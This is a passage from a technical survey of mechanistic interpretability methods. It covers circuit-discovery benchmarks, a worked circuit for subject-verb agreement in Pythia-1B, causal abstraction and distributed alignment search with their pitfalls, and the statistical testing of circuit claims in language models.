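| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The CMD figures are for indirect objects. Over all the tasks, integrated gradients over inputs did best on average on both scores.

Surprisingly, real swaps did worse than approximations of them. This may be partly because swaps are so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for them. They also point out that the benchmark tests what happens when thousands of connections are corrupted at the same time, which even an exact swap of one connection may not predict. Rankings of whole components did worse than rankings of connections, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so circuits made of whole components cannot be as small.

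*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports notable gains from a competition later that year. One team averaged the scores of four methods. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs, with no change in CMD. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. This method matched or beat the best baselines on CMD in several cases, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs.

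Matryoshka attribution then took first place, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test set against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaves just like the model has a faithfulness of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the outputs of its circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model's did. The method is good at finding components that promote the right answer, but the resulting circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

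Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards this. CPR also gives most of its weight to large circuits, because sizes from 50% to 100% make up half the area, and a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit scores the base answer above the source answer and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka attribution scores higher than integrated gradients on this measure or slightly lower, depending on the kind of component.

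The ranking can reverse when circuits are scored by CMD instead of CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the published Matryoshka circuits with those from their own search over sets. Summed over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for their circuits and 1.0 for Matryoshka's, which gives average distances of about 0.24 and 0.92. They attribute most of Matryoshka's lead on CPR to overshooting. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining what a model does, and a high rank on the CPR leaderboard is a poor indicator of a low CMD.

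### One search from start to finish

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues used several of these tools to find out how Pythia-1B makes a verb agree with its subject. Each pair has a phrase between subject and verb and differs only in the subject's number, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They searched on 400 pairs and scored the result on 192 others. The search had four stages:

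1. Score every neuron with relevance patching at the positions that matter.
2. Ablate and swap each of the 128 heads at the final position.
3. Test which neurons act through which heads.
4. Assemble a small circuit, then ablate and swap all of it together.

To score the neurons, Yao and colleagues followed *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and multiplied each neuron's activation by its slope. This method needs no source prompt because it uses the activation itself instead of its difference from the source. Using the activation or the difference gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order. Scoring every neuron at one position over 400 prompts took about 40 seconds on one GPU. The researchers treated these scores as hypotheses to test by intervention.

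The heads were few enough to test directly. The best, head 7 in layer 13, had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% by itself. The next best, head 2 in layer 15, had 14% on the lower of its two scores.

To link a neuron at the subject to a head, they swapped the neuron twice. The second time, they held what the head copies from the neuron's position at its base value. If, in a made-up example, the neuron's sufficiency were 10% in the first test and 3% in the second, the head would account for the other 7 percentage points. For neurons after the head, they swapped the head instead, then restored the neuron to its base value and measured how much of the head's effect disappeared.

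The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head, head 7 in layer 13. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and respond to plural nouns. One neuron in layer 9, for example, has an average activation of about 3.6 on plural nouns and −0.1 on singular nouns and other words. The head carries the information to the final position, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb. Three support the correct form and five work against it. Ablating those five together strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

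The output measure, the log-probability of the base verb minus that of the source verb, averaged +3.48 on the base prompts and −3.48 on the sources. Mean ablation of the circuit on the base lowered it to +0.76, and swapping in the source activations lowered it to −2.29, which gives the scores quoted earlier:

- Necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%
- Sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

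For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on the same head together with all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions. This gave 83% and 88%, so the 18 neurons have nearly as much effect as the full set. When they left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other neurons' activations with those from random sentences, the preference stayed between +3.5 and +3.7, whether or not the random sentence's subject had the same grammatical number.

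The head accounts for most of both scores, and the neurons add 11 points of necessity and 15 of sufficiency. These totals are weak evidence about the ten subject neurons. Swapping the whole circuit gives the head its source activation regardless of what those neurons do, so they can affect the result only by other routes. The evidence for including them comes from the path tests and from separate tests of subject neurons. In the finished model, the 31 highest-ranked subject neurons were enough to reach 50% on both scores without any head in the set.

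### Does the circuit work on other sentences?

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with one sentence pattern and then tested it on sentences with other patterns, including 80 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each WikiText sentence, they manually wrote a counterpart with the opposite grammatical number.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
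| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed at 82% with 13 new subject nouns and at 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs. Activations from a different pattern usually worked too, but those from sentences with nothing in between gave a sufficiency of only 53% to 59% in the three longer patterns.

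Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", caused the clearest failure. Sufficiency fell to 42%, and after the swap the model still preferred the original verb by 0.56. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the final position may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun. If so, the circuit explains agreement in that setting, and the model needs other neurons to choose the verb elsewhere. Yao and colleagues did not search for those other neurons.

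### The circuit changes after the behaviour settles

Pythia-1B learned agreement early. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it got both members of a pair right 99.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% at the end. Repeating the search on copies saved during training showed that the components behind this performance kept changing. The head columns below give the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency scores. The last column gives an estimate of how many subject neurons it took to reach 50% on both scores.

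| Training step | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 2, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

The leading head at step 2,000 had almost no role by the end, and the head that replaced it was not among the top five at first. The neurons largely stayed the same, with 18 of the 21 in the set at step 18,000 still in the final set, but the path tests showed neurons shifting from the old head to the new one.

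The same study covered ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, which differed in their random starting points. The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end in six of them, and no run kept the same top three heads. Most runs also needed fewer neurons as training went on. The two clearest exceptions had sudden setbacks in training, and their neuron counts jumped at the same points. A circuit found in one checkpoint may therefore be out of date in a later one, even if the model performs just as well.

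### Choices made by hand

Much of this search depended on judgement, which Yao and colleagues describe openly. They began with 21 candidate neurons, including some they picked by hand because those neurons wrote along a learned direction for grammatical number. They then dropped the three whose removal mattered least. The remaining 18 all rank in the top 35 under both relevance patching and integrated gradients. This is reassuring, although the researchers had used relevance patching to help choose the neurons.

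They also chose to follow a single head. Head 2 in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition carry number information too, so they do not present the circuit as the model's complete mechanism for agreement. They left out the MLP block in the first layer because ablating it at the subject made the model much worse at predicting the verb, raising the average loss by 0.82. Ablating the block in layer 5 changed almost nothing. They suspect that the first block creates the number signal that the circuit carries. If that is right, the circuit begins after the model has computed whether the subject is singular or plural.

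The study covers one grammatical rule in English, and its authors say that turning their steps into a general procedure would take more work. The gradient scores reduced more than 100,000 neurons to a list that people could inspect in minutes, but choosing the final 18 still took several rounds of inspection and testing.

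## Testing what information a component carries

Replacing one attention head's output in Pythia-1B on "The guard near the doctors" with its output on "The guards near the doctors" can change the verb from "is" to "are". This shows that the head matters for agreement, but not that it encodes the subject's grammatical number. The swap would also change the verb if the head carried the choice of verb, or some other property that differs between the two prompts.

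Causal abstraction is a framework for testing what a component encodes. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the model follows, swap the same quantity in the algorithm and in the model, and check whether both give the same answer. The test has six steps:

1. Write the supposed algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one.
2. Assign one of its intermediate variables to a component of the model.
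3. Choose a base and a source, and work out the variable's value on the source.
4. Run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to that value. The result is the predicted answer.
5. Run the model on the base with the component set to its source activation.
6. Repeat for many pairs, and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs with a match. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to measure how closely a network follows an algorithm, since it may do so only approximately. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, caution that high accuracy is evidence that the algorithm matches the network on the tested pairs, but does not establish that it describes the network in general.

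The full definition is stricter because it also specifies where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under corresponding interventions without this information. A "constructive" abstraction therefore gives each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a rule for converting their activations into the variable's value.

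### Adding three numbers

The earlier example of adding *i*, *j* and *k* shows why the choice of pairs matters. If a component encodes the subtotal *i* + *j*, as hypothesized, then replacing its value on the base (1, 2, 3) with its value from the source (4, 5, 6) should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The table shows what the network would output after a swap from this source and two others, depending on what the component carries.

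| What the component supplies | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 3) | Source (2, 1, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* + *j* | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| *i* alone | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| *j* alone | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| *k* alone | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| *i* + *j* + *k* | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The source (4, 5, 6) distinguishes the subtotal hypothesis from all its rivals. The source (4, 5, 3) has the same third number as the base, so it cannot distinguish the subtotal from the full sum. If every pair in the test were like this, a component holding the full sum would score 100% on the subtotal hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is wrong. With the source (2, 1, 8), the subtotal is still 3, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a component the model doesn't use would also pass.

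A component that doesn't carry the tested variable can still match the prediction by coincidence, and the rate at which this happens is the baseline. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, an unused component matches on 6.7% of pairs, because the two subtotals are equal that often. A component holding the full sum matches on 10%. The baseline is much higher when a task has only two answers. If the source changes the variable on half of the pairs, and each change reverses the predicted answer, an unused component matches on 50%.

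### Learning which direction to swap

A network can encode the subtotal *i* + *j* without any single neuron holding it. Suppose one neuron holds *i* + *j* + *k*, another holds *i* + *j* − *k*, and the output copies the first. Their activations are (6, 0) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) on the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the first neuron's base activation with its source activation changes the output to 15, and doing the same for the second neuron leaves the output at 6. But the average of the two neurons always equals the subtotal. If we change that average from its base value of 3 to its source value of 9 and keep the difference between the neurons fixed, the activations become (12, 6) and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

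This is a swap along a direction in activation space. For a direction *v* of length 1, the formula is:

new activation = base + [(source − base) · *v*] *v*

In the example, *v* points equally along both neurons, and the swap raises each of them by 6.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from data. The experimenter picks a layer, a token position and the number of directions to swap. As Grant and colleagues describe it, the procedure swaps activations along trial directions for many pairs of inputs and compares the model's answers with the algorithm's. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to make the algorithm's answers more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures the final accuracy on new pairs.

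An early success involved a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two checks, but could separate the checks by rotating the activation space.

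Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs a new round of training for every layer and position where the variable might be. Chang and colleagues reduce this work by first making ordinary swaps at many places and comparing their effects with those of changing the variable in the algorithm. They then run DAS only where the effects match best. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, this took about a twentieth as long as a full search and gave similar accuracy.

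Learning the direction also weakens the evidence, because DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted answers. High accuracy may mean that the model uses the variable, or only that the search found a direction that controls the output.

### Directions that act through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues raised an objection of this kind in 2023. It involves two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The other can change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it does not vary between ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two can change the answer even though neither direction normally helps produce it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed.

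Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when the right answer is A and −1 when it is B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, though a positive value would make later layers favour A. The model chooses its answer using a signal outside this activation. The base prompt has answer B and activation (−1, 0), and the source prompt has answer A and activation (1, 0).

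| What we swap | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| The direction halfway between them | (0, 1) | Moves towards A |

Swapping activations along the halfway direction turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. DAS would select this direction because the swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a result is an illusion, since the swap depends on a part of the activation that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

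In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that changing a part of the activation that later layers don't use does not make a result false. The direction that encodes a variable can lie partly along such unused directions. In the two-neuron adder, for example, the output copies only the first neuron, but the direction that encodes the subtotal points equally along both. The swap changes the unused second neuron by 6 and still transfers the right quantity.

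The two examples differ in the part of the activation that later layers use. In the adder, this part is the first neuron, which varies on ordinary inputs and produces the ordinary answer, whereas in the illusion it is a coordinate that is always 0 until the swap. An experimenter can check for this difference by measuring how much the activation varies on ordinary prompts along the part of the direction that affects the output. If it hardly varies, the swap is probably using a dormant pathway.

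### Joining two unrelated directions

That check is not enough to rule out what Sutter and colleagues call a "parasite feature", which joins a direction that separates inputs by one property to a direction that controls an unrelated part of the output. Both directions can be in normal use, so the feature can pass the check.

They demonstrated this with a rule that English does not have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, the verb after "The man next to the counter" should be "is", and the verb after "The woman next to the counter" should be "are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but it represents both gender and number, and the researchers could train a swap that made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

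The trained swap uses a general linear map, which is slightly more flexible than the rotation in standard DAS. With a rotation, the swap reads the difference between source and base along some direction and writes it back along the same one. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, provided the two are not at right angles. Suppose the coordinates are (gender, number), with the base "man" at (−1, −2) and the source "woman" at (1, −2), and the model predicts a plural verb when the number coordinate is positive. If the swap reads only gender, the difference is 2. If it writes along (1, 3), it adds 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6) to "man" and moves it to (1, 4). The model then predicts "are", even though both words are singular.

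Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. Therefore, even with linear maps, matching the algorithm's answers is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

The second case is more worrying because its variable is plausible, unlike the gender rule. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. The benchmark MIB includes the hypothesis that models represent this carry as a separate variable. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this change in Llama-3.1-8B. The more flexible map succeeded, and Sutter and colleagues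 then checked what information it had located.

Researchers moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane defined by the map and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal of the plane separated additions with a carry from those without, and the perpendicular diagonal controlled whether the answer rose or fell by 10. When they repeated the test on real subject–verb agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that produces its ordinary answer, and the direction that separates the inputs could align with the one that controls the output.

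Sutter and colleagues also deleted the whole plane from the activation. Llama's addition accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes, so the chosen plane is nearly irrelevant to ordinary addition. Other components may have compensated for its loss, so the researchers call the result strong evidence rather than proof. They also trained swaps in which the same carry signal changed the answer by amounts other than 10. Real carrying doesn't involve such changes, so the swap's success at ±10 is weak evidence about how the model adds.

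None of this rules out a carry variable in Llama. The model might encode one in a form that a linear map cannot isolate.

### When every algorithm fits

An obvious response to a failed linear search is to allow curved maps as well. There are reasons to want them, since some networks do encode information nonlinearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof needs a few further assumptions:

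- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's variables in order.

The first three usually hold for language models, at least approximately. The map can then act like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the map can identify the base and the source, then choose an activation that produces the predicted answer, since one always exists. In that case, perfect accuracy is not evidence about the network, because the map itself is matching inputs to answers.

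Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. Their algorithm for indirect object identification has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. It was also high in the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

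Flexible maps also hid differences between layers. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps isolated the two checks well in the first layer but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps had almost perfect accuracy in all three layers. A researcher would therefore conclude that the information becomes harder to isolate in later layers only if they used linear maps.

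Probes have the same problem, because a sufficiently complex probe can learn a property itself instead of revealing what the model has computed. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Linear maps did better. As Pythia-410M learned the indirect object task, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But it was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

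One remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues found that the nonlinear map's accuracy on the indirect object task was low when the training and test sets shared no names. The map had done well on new sentences that reused names from the training set, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this kind of test. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but they say a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. A map that works only on the examples used to find it can't do this. For example, if a child tells whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike by checking each pair and comparing the results, the same method should work for pairs of arrows.

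A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how models would behave on changed versions of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and a changed version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The variables helped predict the model's behaviour on variants that could mislead other prediction methods. This result supports testing on new inputs, but it does not settle how flexible a map should be.

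### Activations outside the normal range

Swapping activations along the right direction, like swapping individual coordinates, can put the network in a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues tested for this in three widely used methods, including a form of DAS applied to a 7-billion-parameter language model. All three had the intended effect on behaviour, but the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other.

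A small example shows how an intervention can mislead. A network uses three units to sort inputs into classes A and B, and answers A if the units' total is above zero. Each class contains two kinds of input. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, which should change the answer to A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
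| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both interventions succeed, but the first succeeds only because unit 3 becomes active, which never happens on a real input. When Grant and colleagues moved the shifted activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, unit 3 became inactive and the answer was no longer A. The original success is therefore not evidence of how the network recognises class A.

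An unnatural activation can also have side effects that the test does not detect. Grant and colleagues added a signal from the surrounding context to the example. The same intervention produced answer A when the signal was weak but a third answer, C, when it was stronger, even though the stronger signal would not produce C on an ordinary run. An experiment that used only the weak signal would count the intervention as a success.

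Some unnatural activations are harmless. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap may give that coordinate a value that never occurs with the rest of the activation, but the output will still be correct as long as the sign is. Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim being tested. It may not affect a claim about which variable controls the answer, but it could undermine a claim about which units compute the answer.

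The proposed remedy is an extra penalty during training. After a swap in the adding example, the activation should represent a subtotal of 9 and a third number of 3. Natural inputs such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3) have these values, so their average activation is used as a target. The penalty grows as the swapped activation moves away from this target. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

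A simulated network with ten classes gave clearer evidence. Training on the penalty alone, instead of on the predicted answers, cut the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy of 99.9% rather than 99.7%. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 runs, larger distances during training went with lower accuracy on the left-out classes and explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

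Grant and colleagues acknowledge that these settings are simple and that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. The penalty may also miss parasite features, because the direction that controls the output can be one the model regularly uses. The swapped activation may then fall within the model's normal range, even though the base input would never produce it.

### An easy swap and a harder one

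Where a swap is made also affects how much it can reveal. *Circuit Condensation* tested Wang and colleagues' account of indirect object identification in three versions of GPT-2 small:

- a condensed version, retrained so that a few dozen connections can do the task
- a larger circuit in the original weights, chosen to match the condensed version's accuracy
- the whole original model

The test treated the published account as an algorithm with two variables. In that algorithm, the name mover heads carry the name to output, and the S-inhibition heads that feed them carry the signal about which name to avoid. Each figure below is the interchange intervention accuracy from three runs of 200 prompt pairs each.

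| What the test swaps | Condensed version | Circuit in original weights | Whole original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' output to the logits | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition heads' output to the name movers | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Control: heads with no published role | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Control: a hypothesis applied to a different task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The swap next to the output is an easy test to pass. Name movers write a name into the final residual stream, so giving them their activations from a prompt about "John" will raise the logit of "John" whichever algorithm the model used to arrive at that name. Similarly, swapping the total in the adding example changes the answer to 15 whether the network computed *i* + *j* first, computed *j* + *k* first, or added all three numbers at once. The scores of 0.985 to 0.995 confirm that name movers write the answer,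 but they provide no evidence about the earlier steps.

Swapping the S-inhibition heads tests one of those steps. After the swap, the name movers receive a signal from the source about which name to avoid, and they have to apply it to the names in the base. If they found the right name without that signal, the swap would change nothing. The scores are far above both controls, so the signal affects the choice as the algorithm predicts. The scores also distinguish the three versions, which the easy swap could not do.

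Some of the difference may come from circuit size. The circuit in the original weights has 61 heads, compared with 24 in the condensed version. When the larger circuit was cut to the same number of connections as the smaller one, it could no longer do the task in two of the three runs. In the third it still worked and scored 0.845 on the harder swap, compared with 0.965 for the condensed version.

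The 0.930 figure is for a model whose weights were changed. For GPT-2 small itself, the figure is 0.645, so the swap failed to give the predicted answer on about a third of pairs. One possible reason is that information about the repeated name also reaches the output through connections that the test did not change. Wang and colleagues reversed the average logit difference when they swapped the same heads' outputs along every later route.

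## How many swaps a circuit claim needs

An accuracy of 0.645 over 600 pairs of prompts has a standard error of about 0.02 if the pairs are independent, so another 600 pairs could easily give 0.62 or 0.67. Running more pairs narrows that range. Researchers also often introduce errors that are harder to notice by picking the best of many components on the same prompts they use to report its score, and by using a cutoff to decide which components belong to the circuit.

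### How much scores vary between prompts

Even exact swaps give a component different scores on different pairs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) swapped the connections of GPT-2 small one at a time and found that a connection's score often had a standard deviation close to half its mean. The standard error of an average over *n* pairs is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so averaging over 100 pairs gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take more than 400 pairs.

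An error of 5% hardly matters for a connection that scores twice the cutoff, but it can decide whether a connection near the cutoff is in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated a gradient-based search on each version. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that index if they shared about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would mean sharing about 89.

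Some of these circuits were also poor. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for indirect objects disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect a search that hasn't found a working circuit to return the same one twice.

Better estimates remove some of the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) modified integrated gradients to weight each step by how far the activation moves during it. Circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. But when they extracted a circuit for each prompt, the circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small split into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Adding prompts from one template can't fix this, because it only makes the result for that template more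 precise. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an index of 0.799, perhaps because they averaged scores over whole datasets before extracting a circuit.

### Checking a head chosen from many

Suppose that swapping a head changes the logit difference on six pairs by 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, an average of 0.3. Frank ran a sign-flip test on a head in Qwen3-8B, and with only six pairs we can do the same test by hand. If the head had no effect, all 64 combinations of signs would be equally likely. Only the actual combination and the one with all six positive give an average of 0.3 or more, so the probability of a result this high would be 2/64, or 3.1%.

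A bootstrap interval shows how precise the average is. We draw six results at random from the original six, allowing repeats, take their average, and do this many times. The middle 95% of these averages runs from about 0.12 to 0.45.

Both calculations assume that the researcher chose the head before looking at the results. If a researcher tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and none had any effect, we would expect 144 × 2/64 = 4.5 of them to do this well by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.035%. Six pairs can't meet that threshold, because the smallest p-value they can produce is 1/64, or 1.6%.

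Another solution is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on a second. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this for a copying task in a model with 144 heads, using ablation instead of swaps. The rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974. On the second set, the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474.

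Random heads provide a baseline for such a figure. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen heads' effect, and the average draw had an effect of 0.029 nats, or 0.051 when the random heads came from the same layers. But the chosen heads also affected an arithmetic task. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, which is within the middle 90% of random draws (−0.130 to 0.163). The heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they are specific to it is weak. In a swap test, the random heads should also receive their source activations at the same token positions as the chosen heads, as in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*.

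A bootstrap that treats repeated measurements of the same prompt as independent gives intervals that are too narrow. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples carry misleading labels. Swapping in attention outputs from correctly labeled prompts at three layers of Pythia-1B recovered 98.4% of the lost probability of the right answer. The 400 observations combined a smaller number of questions with different orderings of the same eight examples. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples related observations together, gave an interval of 84.2% to 111.7%.

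A cutoff can also magnify small differences between methods. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adjusting a swap to the same strength as a reference swap. On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the adjusted swap's effect differed from the reference's by an average of 0.18 logits with the first method and 0.02 with the second. Of the 175 answer changes the reference swap produced, the first method lost 11 and the second lost none.

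### Early tests of whole circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied hypothesis tests to complete circuits. They described three properties of an ideal circuit and devised a test for each:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score. The test counts how often each does.
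- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's. The test compares the real pairing of the two sets of scores with random pairings.
- Minimality: every connection matters more than one from a random path added to the circuit. This involves a test for each connection, so Shi and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the one for repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years passed none, but both were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

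A circuit passes the first two tests if the data contain no strong evidence against it, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. A stricter approach is to accept a circuit claim only when there is positive evidence for it.

### The smallest sufficient set in six models

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many swaps such evidence requires. To check their method against exact answers, they first ran an exhaustive experiment on indirect object identification. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five Stanford models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random seed.

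The base and source prompts differed in which name they repeated, so they had different correct answers. Each swap replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the final token of the base prompt with the same heads' outputs on the source prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the source's answer a higher probability than the base's. A set was sufficient if swapping it succeeded on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

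For each model, He and colleagues used 1,024 pairs to pick the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. They then tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 other pairs, which took about 33.6 million swaps per model. They also tested all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads, in case the shortlist had left out a smaller sufficient set.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed |
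|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads from the published circuit. In each of the other models, exactly one pair of heads is sufficient. This difference can't be inferred from the models' accuracy.

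The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. At 91%, GPT-2 small would need four of its 14 shortlisted heads, and seeds 49 and 343 would need three. At 95%, some of the five Stanford models need two heads and others need three, although the models differ only in their seed. The count can also change during training. In the second half of seed 21's training, the best pair's success rate fell from 95.8% to about 94% and then rose to 96.3%. The number of heads needed at the 95% cutoff therefore rose from two to three and then returned to two, while task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

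He and colleagues found similar variation in 30 small recurrent networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but at the 90% cutoff ten of them needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

### Why results near the cutoff take so many swaps

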